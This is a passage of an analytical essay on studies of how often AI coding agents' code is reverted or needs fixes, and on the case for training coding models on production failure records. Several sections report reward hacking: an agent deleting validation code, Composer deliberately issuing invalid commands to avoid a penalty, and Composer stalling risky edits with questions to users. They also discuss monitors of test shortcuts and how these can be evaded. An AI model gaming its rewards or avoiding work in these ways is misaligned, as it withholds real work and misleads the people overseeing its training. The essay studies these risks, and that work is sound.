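The two figures are also hard to reconcile. If both described the same totals, the number of merged pull requests would have fallen by more than half (1.579 ÷ 3.427 = 0.46), but Faros says that each developer merged 16.2 percent more pull requests. All three figures could be right if they are averages over different groups of teams or organizations, but then the 242.7 percent would not describe the change across all customers combined. Faros introduces the 242.7 percent as a tripling of the "probability" of an incident, then explains that it is a ratio rather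 than a probability, since one pull request can be linked to several incidents.

The vendor DX draws a milder conclusion from its own data in its *State of AI Impact in Engineering Q2 Report*, which says that AI has made writing code faster but has not yet made delivery feel faster. DX advises companies to pair every measure of output with a measure of quality, such as how confident developers are in their changes.

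### Reverts at Microsoft and outages at Amazon

Microsoft's *Ten Months with Copilot Coding Agent in dotnet/runtime* (2026) compares revert rates directly. The .NET runtime is the software that runs programs written in C# and related languages. Copilot Coding Agent is an AI system that writes code changes on request. Between May 2025 and March 2026, maintainers asked it for 878 changes and merged 535 of them.

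| | Merged changes | Reverted | Revert rate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Copilot Coding Agent | 535 | 3 | 0.6% |
| All other changes | 4,251 | 33 | 0.8% |

Microsoft rightly says that this difference is not statistically meaningful. With three reverts in 535 changes, the 95 percent confidence interval runs from 0.2 to 1.6 percent, so the agent's revert rate could be anywhere from a quarter of the other group's to twice as high.

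The other group is also mixed, with 666 changes from bots that do jobs such as updating software libraries. If none of the 33 reverts undid a bot's change, the human revert rate was 33 ÷ 3,585, or 0.9 percent. Many of the human changes also involved AI. The post's author gathered from colleagues that only a "significant minority" of pull requests are now made without significant help from AI in design, investigation or coding.

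Maintainers opened 518 of the agent's 878 pull requests in 2026, less than 12 weeks before the count, so those changes had little time to fail. If the human changes were spread more evenly over the ten months, the difference in timing would make the agent look better. The count also includes only reverts with "revert" in the title, so it leaves out faults that developers repaired with a new change.

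News reports of outages are even weaker evidence about failure rates, because they leave out how many AI-assisted changes caused no trouble. Amazon said that AI-assisted changes were involved in just one of its four serious retail incidents in March 2026. Suppose they had been involved in all four. If AI assisted with 80 percent of the company's changes and had no effect on their risk, we would still expect about three of the four incidents to involve it. The reports are a reason for Amazon to examine those changes, but they can't show that AI made its changes riskier.

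### Agent-written changes and later bug fixes

Counting follow-up fixes can catch faults that developers repaired without a revert. In *Who Finishes the Job?*, Takerngsaksiri, Duong and Barnett (2026) studied merged pull requests by five coding agents in popular open-source projects. For each one, they looked for a later pull request that was merged within 30 days, was classified as a fix and edited at least one of the same files.

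This test alone is too loose, since 22.9 percent of the agents' changes had such a follow-up. The researchers therefore had an AI model judge whether each follow-up repaired something the earlier change had introduced. One of the researchers relabelled a sample by hand and confirmed 54 of the 60 fixes the model had identified.

Over the same months, 74 of 2,012 agent changes (3.7 percent) needed a verified fix, compared with 95 of 4,063 human changes (2.3 percent). Within the same projects, the odds of a fix were 1.62 times as high for agent changes, with a 95 percent interval from 1.10 to 2.39. The overall gap is about 13 extra fixes per 1,000 merged changes.

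In *Do These Violent Delights Have Violent Ends?*, Xia and Miller (2026) followed individual lines of code in 182 open-source projects from May 2025 to May 2026. They compared agent and human lines with a hazard ratio, which measures how quickly an event happens in one group relative to another. If, on a given day, developers edit 1 in every 1,000 human lines untouched since the merge and 1.5 in every 1,000 such agent lines, the hazard ratio for that day is 1.5.

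| Later event | Hazard ratio, agent against human lines | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Any edit or deletion | 1.11 | 0.85–1.45 |
| Any correction | 1.49 | 1.05–2.12 |
| Bug fix | 1.51 | 1.06–2.16 |
| Revert | 1.42 | 0.57–3.54 |

Lines written by agents were not clearly more likely to change overall than lines written by humans, but they were more likely to be changed by a bug fix. Within 180 days of merging, bug fixes had changed 4.0 percent of agent lines and 2.7 percent of human lines. The interval for reverts is wide: the rate for agent lines could have been anywhere from about half the human rate to more than three times it.

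The result for edits of any kind varied greatly between projects. Agent lines changed sooner, relative to human lines, in projects that merged more pull requests without review. A 10-percentage-point rise in the unreviewed share was associated with a hazard ratio about 6 percent higher. Harvey and DeBellis argue that good testing and fast feedback protect teams from instability, while Faros, a vendor, says its most disciplined customers deteriorated as much as the rest. Xia and Miller's findings offer some support for DORA's view, but the six project characteristics they tested explained only 6 percent of the variation.

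### How long agent-written code survives

Other researchers have measured only how long a new line of code survives before somebody edits or deletes it. This is a weaker measure of failure, because developers also edit sound code to add features, and faulty code can go untouched if nobody uses it. The interest in survival comes partly from a fear that agents write "disposable" code, which developers merge quickly and soon replace.

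Rahman, Begoug and Shihab (2026) tested this idea in *Will It Survive?* by following nearly 650,000 lines from 2,794 pull requests in 215 open-source projects until the end of 2025. Weighting every pull request equally, they found that developers edited agent lines later than human lines in the same projects (hazard ratio 0.83). They found no significant difference when they weighted every line equally.

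In November 2026 the same team published *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code* (Rahman, Begoug and Shihab, 2026), which measures how much such choices matter. The researchers listed nine choices that any such study has to make, including how to follow a line when its file moves, what counts as an edit, and whether to compare code across projects or only within them. They ran 88 analyses with different combinations of these choices. Half were about Devin, an agent that takes on whole tasks, and half were about four agents that developers supervise to varying degrees: Copilot, Codex, Cursor and Claude Code.

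For the supervised agents, the choice of method rarely changed the direction of the result. Their code lasted longer than human code in 24 of the 44 analyses, and 19 found no significant difference. The one analysis in which it changed sooner tracked lines by line number, a method that was correct for only 36 percent of the edits it reported. Most of the advantage came from Copilot.

### How Devin's code gets opposite verdicts

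Different methods gave opposite results on whether Devin's code lasted longer than human code. The estimates below cover all the projects. A ratio below 1 means Devin's code lasted longer, and a ratio above 1 means developers changed it sooner.

| Method | Hazard ratio | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Every line counts once | 0.90 | 0.43–1.89 |
| Every pull request counts once | 1.19 | 0.91–1.55 |
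| Every block of added lines counts once | 1.56 | 1.07–2.28 |
| Every line, without Devin's largest pull request | 1.42 | 0.87–2.34 |
| Every line, only pull requests followed for at least eight months | 1.70 | 1.00–2.90 |
| Every line, with third-party and generated files included | 0.39 | 0.15–1.04 |

One pull request causes much of this disagreement. In it, Devin added 36,537 lines to a project called pdfme, and developers later edited only 4.8 percent of them. The pull request has 41.7 percent of the weight in Devin's results if every line counts equally, but only about 0.2 percent if each of the 412 pull requests does. Leaving it out raises the line-by-line ratio from 0.90 to 1.42.

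The right way to count depends on the question. A maintainer who wants to know whether developers will soon rework Devin's next change should count each pull request once, but counting lines is better for estimating how much of Devin's code will still be there next year. Readers of a study that reports only one of these figures may draw the wrong conclusion about the other question.

Requiring eight months of follow-up raises the ratio to 1.70 because it removes 142 pull requests, including the huge one in pdfme. When Rahman and colleagues followed the remaining pull requests for only five months, the ratio was 1.72, so the longer follow-up doesn't explain the increase.

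The 0.39 in the last row mostly reflects the copied libraries and generated files that projects often store next to their own code, and has little to do with how well Devin writes code. Rebuilding such a file can change every line in it at once. Human pull requests contained 96 percent of the lines in these files, most of them in a single file, so including them makes human code look short-lived.

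Most of the remaining conclusions depend on how uncertainty is calculated. One commit in the study restyled 128 of Devin's lines to satisfy a project's formatting rules. A calculation that treats lines as independent counts this as 128 pieces of evidence, although it was one decision by one developer. Rahman and colleagues instead grouped lines by project, which made the margin of error about 50 times as wide.

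| Devin's code compared with human code | Lasted longer | No significant difference | Changed sooner |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Across projects, lines treated as independent | 5 | 2 | 15 |
| Across projects, lines grouped by project | 1 | 18 | 3 |
| Within projects, lines grouped by project | 0 | 22 | 0 |

The grouped calculation is clearly better because lines in one project often change together. With it, Devin's code changed sooner in only three analyses, about as many as the researchers got when they shuffled the labels at random. These results are therefore not good evidence that Devin's code is disposable.

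There is also no good evidence that Devin's code lasts as long as human code. Only 31 projects contained both, so the comparison within projects could reliably detect only a hazard ratio below 0.32 or above 3.13. If developers had been changing Devin's code twice as fast as human code, the study would probably have missed it.

### Whether the bug-fix results hold up

Rahman and colleagues also reran five published study designs on their own data. Two other research teams had reported differences between individual agents and human developers. When Rahman and colleagues used those teams' designs and compared agents with humans only within the same project, the differences disappeared, except that Copilot's code lasted longer than human code.

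The rerun of Xia and Miller's design is more relevant to failure rates. The hazard ratio for corrections was 0.68 when edits were classified as bug fixes by keyword rules, and 1.37 when they were classified by AI models. The direction of the result therefore depended on the classifier, although neither result was statistically significant.

The AI models classify commits more accurately than the keyword rules do. The commit that restyled 128 lines had a title beginning with "fix:", so the keyword rules labeled it a bug fix, while two of the three AI models labeled it an improvement to existing code. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, the keyword rules scored 0.38 against human labels, and the AI models scored about 0.7, as high as the agreement between two people. The 1.37 is therefore the more believable estimate, and is close to the 1.49 that Xia and Miller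 found with a classifier that scored 0.94 on a sample of 100 commits.

But in the same paper, Rahman and colleagues also found that about 24 percent of the commits that edited each group's code were bug fixes, whether the code came from Devin, the supervised agents or people. They corrected that figure for the AI models' mistakes. If developers edit agent code no sooner than human code and the same share of those edits are fixes, agent code doesn't need more fixing.

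The rerun could not test the 1.62 from Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, because it counted every later edit instead of verified fixes. In their paper, the agent that wrote the original change also submitted 69.6 percent of the verified fixes. Rahman and colleagues read 20 cases in which Devin had edited its own code, and in 14 of them the edit continued the original work or was the next item in a series. Some of the verified fixes may likewise have finished a job that the agent had split into several pull requests, so the 1.62 should be read with caution.

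Overall, agent-written code in these projects probably needed slightly more bug fixes than human code, but the difference could come from how the researchers classified later edits. All of these studies except Xia and Miller's cover code merged before August 2025, and coding agents have improved a great deal since then.

### People choose which tasks to give AI

None of these studies assigned tasks at random. At Microsoft, maintainers gave the agent more limited tasks and kept more of the complex work themselves. Test code made up 65.7 percent of the lines in the agent's merged changes, compared with 49.9 percent in a sample of human ones. A mistake in a test can waste developers' time, but it doesn't reach users as a mistake in the runtime can.

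Reviewers then made a second selection. Of the pull requests they decided on, they merged 67.9 percent of the agent's and 87.1 percent of those from Microsoft employees. The 0.6 percent revert rate therefore describes the agent's changes after maintainers had picked suitable tasks and turned down about a third of the results. The agent's merge rate rose from 42 percent in the first month to about 71 percent in early 2026, which Microsoft attributes partly to people learning which tasks to assign. Choosing tasks better could also lower the revert rate without any improvement in the agent.

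Comparing code within one project removes differences between projects, but people still choose which tasks to give agents. That choice could also make agents look worse than they are, for instance if developers use them mostly on neglected code that already has many bugs. RADAR's low revert and incident rates at Meta have the same limitation, since the system merges only changes that look safe.

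A company can still learn from such figures. The .NET team has evidence that its current way of choosing tasks and reviewing the results leads to few reverts, and a sudden rise in reverts would be worth investigating. The figures don't show that the team could safely give the agent harder tasks or review its changes less.

A fair comparison would randomly assign tasks to an agent or a person, using only tasks that maintainers think either could do. Reviewers would ideally not know who wrote each change. If the true rates of verified fixes were 3.7 and 2.3 percent, as in the study by Takerngsaksiri and colleagues, the trial would need about 2,550 merged changes in each group for an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between revert rates of 0.6 and 0.8 percent would take about 27,000 in each group. At the .NET team's pace of 535 merged agent changes in ten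 months, even the smaller trial would take about four years, and the agent would have changed by then. Meta could finish it much sooner because of the number of changes that RADAR handles.

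## The case for training AI on failure records, premise by premise

Models that write code learn largely from tests, which miss faults that nobody thought to test for, such as the one in the payout change. Tests also become less useful as models improve, since a model learns nothing from a test that all its attempts pass. Cursor, which makes an AI code editor, reports in *Introducing Composer 2.5* that its model learned to solve most of its training problems before training had finished.

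The proposal is to train models on what happens after a change ships. If engineers revert a model's change, or the change causes an incident, training penalizes the model and makes similar work less likely. The best argument for this is that companies test code because they want software that keeps working. The argument gets stronger as companies merge more code that nobody has read, because a failure in production may then be the first sign of a fault.

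The proposal depends on six premises:

- People or tools record the failures.
- They blame the right change.
- Labels arrive soon enough, and often enough, to train on.
- The penalty reflects how severe the failure was.
- The record still tracks harm once a model has trained on it.
- Avoiding failure does not crowd out useful work.

### From a failed change to a model update

Suppose an AI agent had written the payout change. To train the agent on the rollback, the company would first need a log of the text the model received, every token it produced, the probability it gave each token, and the version of the model. The log has to be exact because training adjusts the probabilities of the tokens the model actually produced. The software that runs a coding agent, called a harness, often shortens or rewrites the conversation between steps, so *LEGO-RL* (Du, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) records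 the tokens as the model produces them. A harness may also call the model for background jobs, such as summarizing a long session. *Train What You Deploy* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) warns that an ordinary log mixes these calls with the agent's own decisions, so training could penalize the wrong text.

The company then waits, perhaps for 30 days, and labels the change −1 if it failed and 0 if it did not. A program has to match each late result to its log entry. *Feedback-Normalized Developer Memory for Reinforcement-Learning Coding Agents* (2026) gives an algorithm for delayed feedback that skips learning when it finds no matching entry or has already counted the result.

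Next, the company assigns the label to the model's actions. The simplest way is to give every token the same reward. The Cursor Research Team's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes doing this with a task's final reward. The training algorithm then compares each label with the average and updates the model. If engineers revert 3 percent of changes, the average label is −0.03. Training makes the actions behind a reverted change less likely, because its label is 0.97 below average, and makes the actions behind all other changes slightly more likely, because their labels are 0.03 above it.

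### Published training on live feedback

Several companies already run a loop like this, but with faster signals. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, September 2025) describes how Cursor trains Tab, which suggests a developer's next edit, on whether users accept its suggestions. In the paper's simplified example, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25, and showing nothing earns 0. A suggestion with probability p of being accepted earns 0.75p − 0.25(1 − p), or p − 0.25, on average, so the model learns to show nothing when p is below 25 percent.

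*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes similar training for Composer, the model behind Cursor's coding agent. Cursor turns users' responses into rewards and can release a new version of the model every five hours. In a test on users, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28 percent more often by Cursor's measure, and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13 percent.

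Persistence is the closest of these measures to a revert rate, but developers also replace good edits, and faulty ones can stay in the code for months. The post reports persistence as a test result and does not list it as part of the reward. It mentions no reverts of merged changes, rollbacks or incidents. Live training isn't Composer's main source of skill, since the *Composer 2 Technical Report* describes large-scale reinforcement learning in simulated coding sessions.

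Cursor now sells a tool that could supply production data. *Bots for the last mile* (Lalkaka, September 2026) introduced Rollouts, a bot that follows a change into production, compares measurements from before and after the deployment, identifies the change suspected of causing a problem and can propose a revert. The announcement doesn't mention training models on the results. SpaceX completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor in August 2026, according to The Information's *Inside Musk’s First Address to Cursor*, and Cursor is now called Grok Build, according to *Cursor has been officially Grok-ified* (Bonifacic, 2026).

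Other published systems also learn from developers while they work. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* describes an open-source counterpart to Tab's training, in which a suggestion counts as rejected if the user hasn't accepted it within 10 seconds. Augment Code's *Reinforcement learning from developer behaviors* describes training on what developers do in the editor. In *Echo*, Dong, Liang and colleagues (2026) at Tencent trained a code completion model on the code users ended up with after correcting its suggestions, and its acceptance rate rose from 25.7 to 35.7 percent.

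The Qwen Team's *The Verification Horizon* (2026) used 125,528 sessions between software engineers and a coding assistant. An AI judge labelled each user reply as positive, negative or neutral about the assistant's previous step. Excluding the opening requests, 20.0 percent of the replies were negative and 3.5 percent were positive. Some users told the assistant to undo an edit, but that is a correction during the work, not a failure in production.

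*Reward Engineering for Software Tasks* (Masud, Wasi and colleagues, 2026) reviews more than 50 papers and sorts their rewards into five types: running the code, similarity to a reference answer, search quality, test coverage, and human or model preferences. None of the five is a record of failures in production. Companies may be training on such records privately, but a published example is hard to find, so the case for doing so rests on its premises rather than on results.

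### Failures that nobody records

Suppose a model writes 10,000 changes and 4 percent of them are faulty. Engineers revert half of the faulty changes. They also revert 1 percent of the sound ones, by mistake or as a precaution.

| | Reverted | Not reverted | Total |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Faulty | 200 | 200 | 400 |
| Sound | 96 | 9,504 | 9,600 |
| Total | 296 | 9,704 | 10,000 |
| Share faulty | 68% | 2.1% | 4% |

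Half of the faulty changes receive no penalty, and training even makes the actions behind them slightly more likely. This matters less if engineers miss faults at random, because a better version of the model still scores better, although the company needs more data to detect the improvement. In that case, the expected revert rate is 1 percent plus 0.49 times the fault rate. If a new version halves its fault rate to 2 percent, its expected revert rate falls from 2.96 to 1.98 percent.

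But engineers don't miss faults at random. They notice a crash much sooner than a rounding error. Suppose they revert 90 percent of conspicuous faults and 10 percent of quiet ones. Two versions of the model might then compare like this:

| | Version A | Version B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Changes with a conspicuous fault | 2% | 1% |
| Changes with a quiet fault | 2% | 5% |
| All faulty changes | 4% | 6% |
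| Reverted changes, including 1% of sound ones | 2.96% | 2.34% |

Training on reverts would favor version B over version A, even though B has 50% more faults. More data would not help, because the revert record ranks the two versions in the wrong order.

Better detection would reduce this bias. Lalkaka writes that missing instrumentation is the most common reason a bad change goes unnoticed, and Rollouts flags such gaps before a change merges. The claim comes from a vendor, but the advice to fill these gaps is sensible. A company could also audit a random sample of the changes nobody reverted and train on the results. An audit of 1,000 of the 9,704 would find about 21 faulty changes, and each could be weighted by 9.7 to account for those outside the sample. At half an hour per change, the audit would take 500 hours. The premise is therefore reasonable for conspicuous failures, but people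 would have to search for the quiet ones.

### Penalties for the wrong change

In the same example, 96 of the 296 penalties, almost one in three, fall on sound changes. One wrong verdict can be unfair to a developer, but a model learns from the average of many. Engineers revert faulty changes 50 times as often as sound ones, so on average the penalties still steer the model away from faulty changes.

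As with missed faults, errors that follow a pattern are the bigger problem. Suppose engineers are nervous about the payout service and revert 5 percent of sound changes there, compared with 0.5 percent in internal tools. The model would be penalized ten times as often for sound payout changes as for sound changes to internal tools. Training could make it overcautious with payouts for reasons unrelated to its code.

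In simulated training, the model attempts each task several times. Du and colleagues score each attempt against the others at the same task, so a hard task doesn't count against the model. This comparison isn't possible in production, because only one version of a change goes live.

A company could instead compare each change with the usual revert rate for that kind of task. If engineers revert 6 percent of payout changes, the model would receive a reward of 0.06 when its payout change survives and −0.94 when it doesn't. The expected rate must be based on the task alone. An ordinary risk score is based on the code the model wrote, so the model could increase its reward by writing code that looks dangerous. And if the forecast from the code were perfect, every kind of change would receive an average reward of zero, so the model would learn nothing.

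Some undeserved penalties are easier to remove. The judge in *The Verification Horizon* recorded whether each user's criticism was negative and whether it was fair. Engineers could similarly mark a revert as precautionary, and the company could drop the penalty if the change later proved sound.

Even when engineers blame the right change, the model still has to learn which of its actions caused the fault. Cursor notes that a task can run to hundreds of thousands of tokens, and calls the final reward "a noisy signal for where it went wrong". For Composer 2.5, it inserted a short hint at the point of a mistake, measured how the hint changed the model's probabilities, and trained the model to act that way without the hint. A postmortem could supply such hints. For the payout change, the hint might be to check the bank's documentation before treating an unfamiliar error as final. That would teach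 the model much more than a penalty spread over the whole session. But only incidents get postmortems, so most reverts would still produce only a −1.

### Labels that come late and rarely

Users usually respond to Composer's suggested edits within an hour. A 30-day observation window would span 144 of its five-hour release cycles, and some changes are reverted after more than 30 days. By the time a change was labeled, the company would be training a different model from the one that wrote it.

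This matters because, as Jackson and colleagues explain in their post on Tab, the basic training method is valid only for actions that come from the current version of the model. The standard correction weights each old action by the ratio of its probability under the current model to its probability under the old one. This correction fails on long tasks. If the current model is 1 percent less likely to produce each of 1,000 tokens, the weight for the whole sequence is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 0.00004, so the example has almost no effect on training. Du and colleagues average the ratio over the tokens, which gives 0.99 here, and limit how much large changes in the ratio can affect an update. This keeps training stable, but the correction is no longer exact, and their system also limits how old the data can be.

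Failures are also rare. At the incident rate in Meta's 2023 data, about 17 of every 10,000 changes would cause incidents. Confirming that a new version of a model causes one-tenth fewer incidents would take about 875,000 changes from each version. Reverts are more common, but detecting a one-tenth reduction from a 3 percent revert rate would still take about 48,000 changes per version. Training doesn't require proof that each update helped, since many small noisy updates can add up to an improvement, but without enough changes to detect that improvement, a company can't tell whether training is working.

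A company could avoid waiting for late labels by training a risk model on old failures and using its score as an immediate reward for the coding model. The reward would then depend on predicted failures rather than recorded ones. *The Verification Horizon* warns against relying on learned reward models like this, because they are static approximations and a stronger model tends to exploit the gap between the score and what people want.

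A better reply is to turn past failures into tests. The Qwen Team builds training tasks from merged fixes. It restores the code to its earlier state and confirms that the tests fail before the fix and pass after it. A company could do the same with its hotfixes. The payout fault would become a task with a simulated bank that goes down for maintenance, and the model could attempt it many times and get a result within minutes. Each test would cover only a kind of failure that has already happened, so the method loses some of the original appeal of production data. But for a company with a few thousand changes a year, it is much more practical than waiting for enough reverts.

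### One penalty for glitches and outages

A flat penalty has the same flaw as the plain failure rate, because it treats a misaligned button the same as a day-long payment outage. If the penalty is proportional to the harm, rare disasters dominate the reward.

Suppose one change in 100 causes a small fault that costs $1,000, and one in 100,000 causes an outage that costs $10 million. Outages then account for $100 of the $110 average cost per change. But a batch of 10,000 changes has a 90 percent chance of containing no outage, so most training updates would respond only to small faults. When an outage did occur, its penalty would be 100 times the total penalty for small faults in a typical batch. Training would strongly discourage everything the model did in that session, including the parts that were fine.

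The harm from a fault also depends on things the model didn't control, such as when the bank goes down for maintenance. A company could base the penalty on the harm that kind of fault usually does, and cap it. The penalty might be 1 for a cosmetic fault, 10 for a partial outage and 100 for a full one. This would be less noisy than using the actual harm and more sensible than a flat penalty, but people would still have to set the values, and the cap would understate the worst outages. A model can learn from these records to avoid common faults, but not disasters so rare that the data hardly contain them.

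### When the model has trained on the record

*Agentic Reinforcement Learning for Real-World Code Repair* (2025) reports that longer training raised an agent's success rate on pull requests to 65 percent, but the agent achieved this by removing validation code. Cursor's model Composer also exploited its reward. Cursor at first discarded examples in which the model issued an invalid command, so Composer learned to avoid a penalty by deliberately issuing one on tasks it would probably fail. Cursor fixed this by counting those examples as failures.

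The same thing could happen with failure records. Any rule that leaves changes out of the data, for instance because nobody could match them to a log entry, rewards a model for producing changes that get left out. The model doesn't need to intend this, because training reinforces whatever came before a good score, and an unrecorded fault scores as well as no fault.

Jackson and colleagues argue that live training makes reward hacking a bigger risk but also harder to get away with, because real users notice when their work isn't done. They add that if the reward captures what users want, a higher score means a better model. This is a fair defense of live feedback over simulated tests, and it also applies to production, where a model can't make a failed payment go through by satisfying a test. But the reward comes from recorded failures, and in the earlier example half of the faulty changes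 were never recorded.

*The Verification Horizon* has the best numbers on how far a reward can drift. The Qwen Team trained a model to pass software tests, with and without a monitor that penalized suspicious shortcuts such as looking up the original solution. These are the averages over three benchmarks:

| Share of attempts | Without monitor | With monitor |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Passed the tests with no detected shortcut | 40.2% | 60.5% |
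| Passed the tests with a detected shortcut | 28.6% | 0.6% |
| Passed the tests in total | 68.8% | 61.1% |

The model trained without the monitor looks better if judged only by tests passed, although it solved far fewer problems without shortcuts. The monitored model's result may be too favorable, because the researchers evaluated it with the same monitor used in training, and it may have learned shortcuts that the monitor misses. They try to limit this by having an AI reviewer look for new shortcuts after each training stage and adding them to the monitor.

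Failure records would need the same upkeep, with regular audits of changes that appear to have succeeded. The premise probably holds for light training with frequent audits, but it becomes less plausible the longer a model trains on a fixed definition of failure.

### Avoiding failure by avoiding work

A model that is only penalized for failures does best by doing nothing. Suppose an agent is asked to fix a bug, and a real fix has a 3 percent chance of causing a failure. The agent could instead make a trivial edit with a 0.1 percent chance of causing one, or leave the code alone. The table gives the average reward for each choice under three rules.

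| Choice | −1 for a failure | +1 for a finished task, −20 for a failure | +1 for a finished task, −50 for a failure |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Trivial edit | −0.001 | −0.02 | −0.05 |
| Real fix | −0.03 | 0.40 | −0.50 |

Under the first rule, making no change scores highest and the real fix scores lowest. Rewarding finished work solves this if the penalty for failure is small enough. With a reward of 1 for a finished task and a penalty of c for a failure, a task is worth attempting only if the chance of failure is below 1 ÷ c. A penalty of 20 makes the model decline any task with more than a 5 percent risk of failure, and a penalty of 50 lowers that limit to 2 percent. By choosing the penalty, the company decides how much risk the model should take, even if nobody thinks of it that way.

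Cursor's training of Composer shows that this can happen. Part of Composer's reward depended on the edits it made, and it learned to put off risky edits by asking the user questions. Its rate of editing would have fallen sharply if Cursor hadn't noticed and changed the reward.

An AI tool can sometimes improve by doing less. After its live training, Tab made 21 percent fewer suggestions and users accepted them at a 28 percent higher rate. If use stayed the same, users accepted about as many suggestions as before (0.79 × 1.28 = 1.01) and were interrupted by fewer unwanted ones. But withholding a security fix is more serious than making a developer type a few extra characters, because it can leave customers exposed for months.

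The best reply is to give larger rewards for more valuable work. If the penalty for a failure is 20, a migration with a 10 percent risk of failure has an expected penalty of 2, so it is worth attempting for a reward of 5 but not for a reward of 1. Somebody then has to value each task and check that the model finished it. That check will probably rely on tests and reviewers, the same signals that failure records were supposed to improve on. Failure records can therefore supplement a reward for useful work but not replace it.

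### Reward, veto, filter or check

A company could use failure records as a direct reward, or it could use them to cancel rewards from other sources, choose training examples, or check models already in use. These uses depend on the premises to different degrees.

| Premise | Direct reward | Veto on other rewards | Filter on training data | Check on deployed systems |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
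| Failures get recorded | Yes | Yes, but tests also count | Partly | Yes, in the same way over time |
| The right change gets the blame | Yes | Yes | Partly | Only well enough to identify the model |
| Labels come soon and often enough | Yes | Yes | No, old records will do | Often enough to detect a large change |
| The penalty reflects severity | Yes | Only enough to decide what triggers a veto | No | No, people can read the worst cases |
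| The record still tracks harm after training | Yes | Yes | Mostly no | No, if it stays out of training |
| Avoiding failure doesn't crowd out work | Yes | Mostly no | Partly | No |

With a veto, the model earns its usual reward for passing tests or finishing a task, but loses it if the change later fails. Masud and colleagues describe a similar published method, which rewards good reasoning only if the code also runs correctly. A veto largely removes the incentive to do nothing, since a failed attempt and no attempt both earn zero. But the model never learns to decline a dangerous task, because an attempt with a 90 percent chance of failing still earns more on average than no attempt. Tests, reviewers or a gate have to stop such attempts. The veto also arrives as late as a direct penalty would, long after the model has trained on the original reward.

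A filter removes failed changes from the examples a model learns to imitate. *Pull Requests as a Training Signal for Repo-Level Code Editing* describes a set of 2 million pull requests cleaned and validated for training, and such a set could also be filtered by later reverts. In the example with 10,000 changes, removing the 296 reverted ones would cut the share of faulty examples from 4 to 2.1 percent and lose only 1 percent of the sound ones. Revert labels are good enough for filtering even though they would be poor evidence against any single change. Filtering also doesn't reward the model for getting changes past the filter, unless the company keeps retraining it on its own surviving changes.

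Even so, filtering out reverted changes may not help much. When the Qwen Team ignored the parts of sessions that drew negative feedback, the model's average score on three benchmarks fell from 41.8 to 37.2 percent. Giving those parts 80 percent of the normal weight raised the average to 44.4 percent. Half weight gave the lowest average, 35.1 percent, so some of the differences may be noise. Training the model to avoid the criticized steps while still learning from the neutral ones beat ordinary training on all five benchmarks in that comparison. Bad examples evidently contain useful information, which a revert filter would discard. The filter would also remove a larger share of hard changes than of easy ones if engineers revert hard changes more often.

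Failure records need the fewest premises when they are used as a check. A company can compare revert rates between versions of a model doing similar work. If the rate doubled from 3 to 6 percent, about 750 changes from each version would usually be enough to detect it. RADAR already does something similar by checking a template's last 60 days before accepting its changes. Past failures can also be used to test a system before it goes live. DoorDash built a benchmark for AI code review that includes pull requests its engineers later reverted or hotfixed, to see whether a reviewer would have caught the fault. DoorDash found that human labels were often wrong, so it compared them with an AI judge's and settled disagreements by hand.

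Revert records are much less useful for checking a model if they are also used to reward it. A falling revert rate could then mean that the model makes fewer mistakes, or that it makes mistakes engineers are less likely to notice. A company that trains on reverts should keep some evidence out of training, such as the results of random audits, and use it to judge whether the model has improved.
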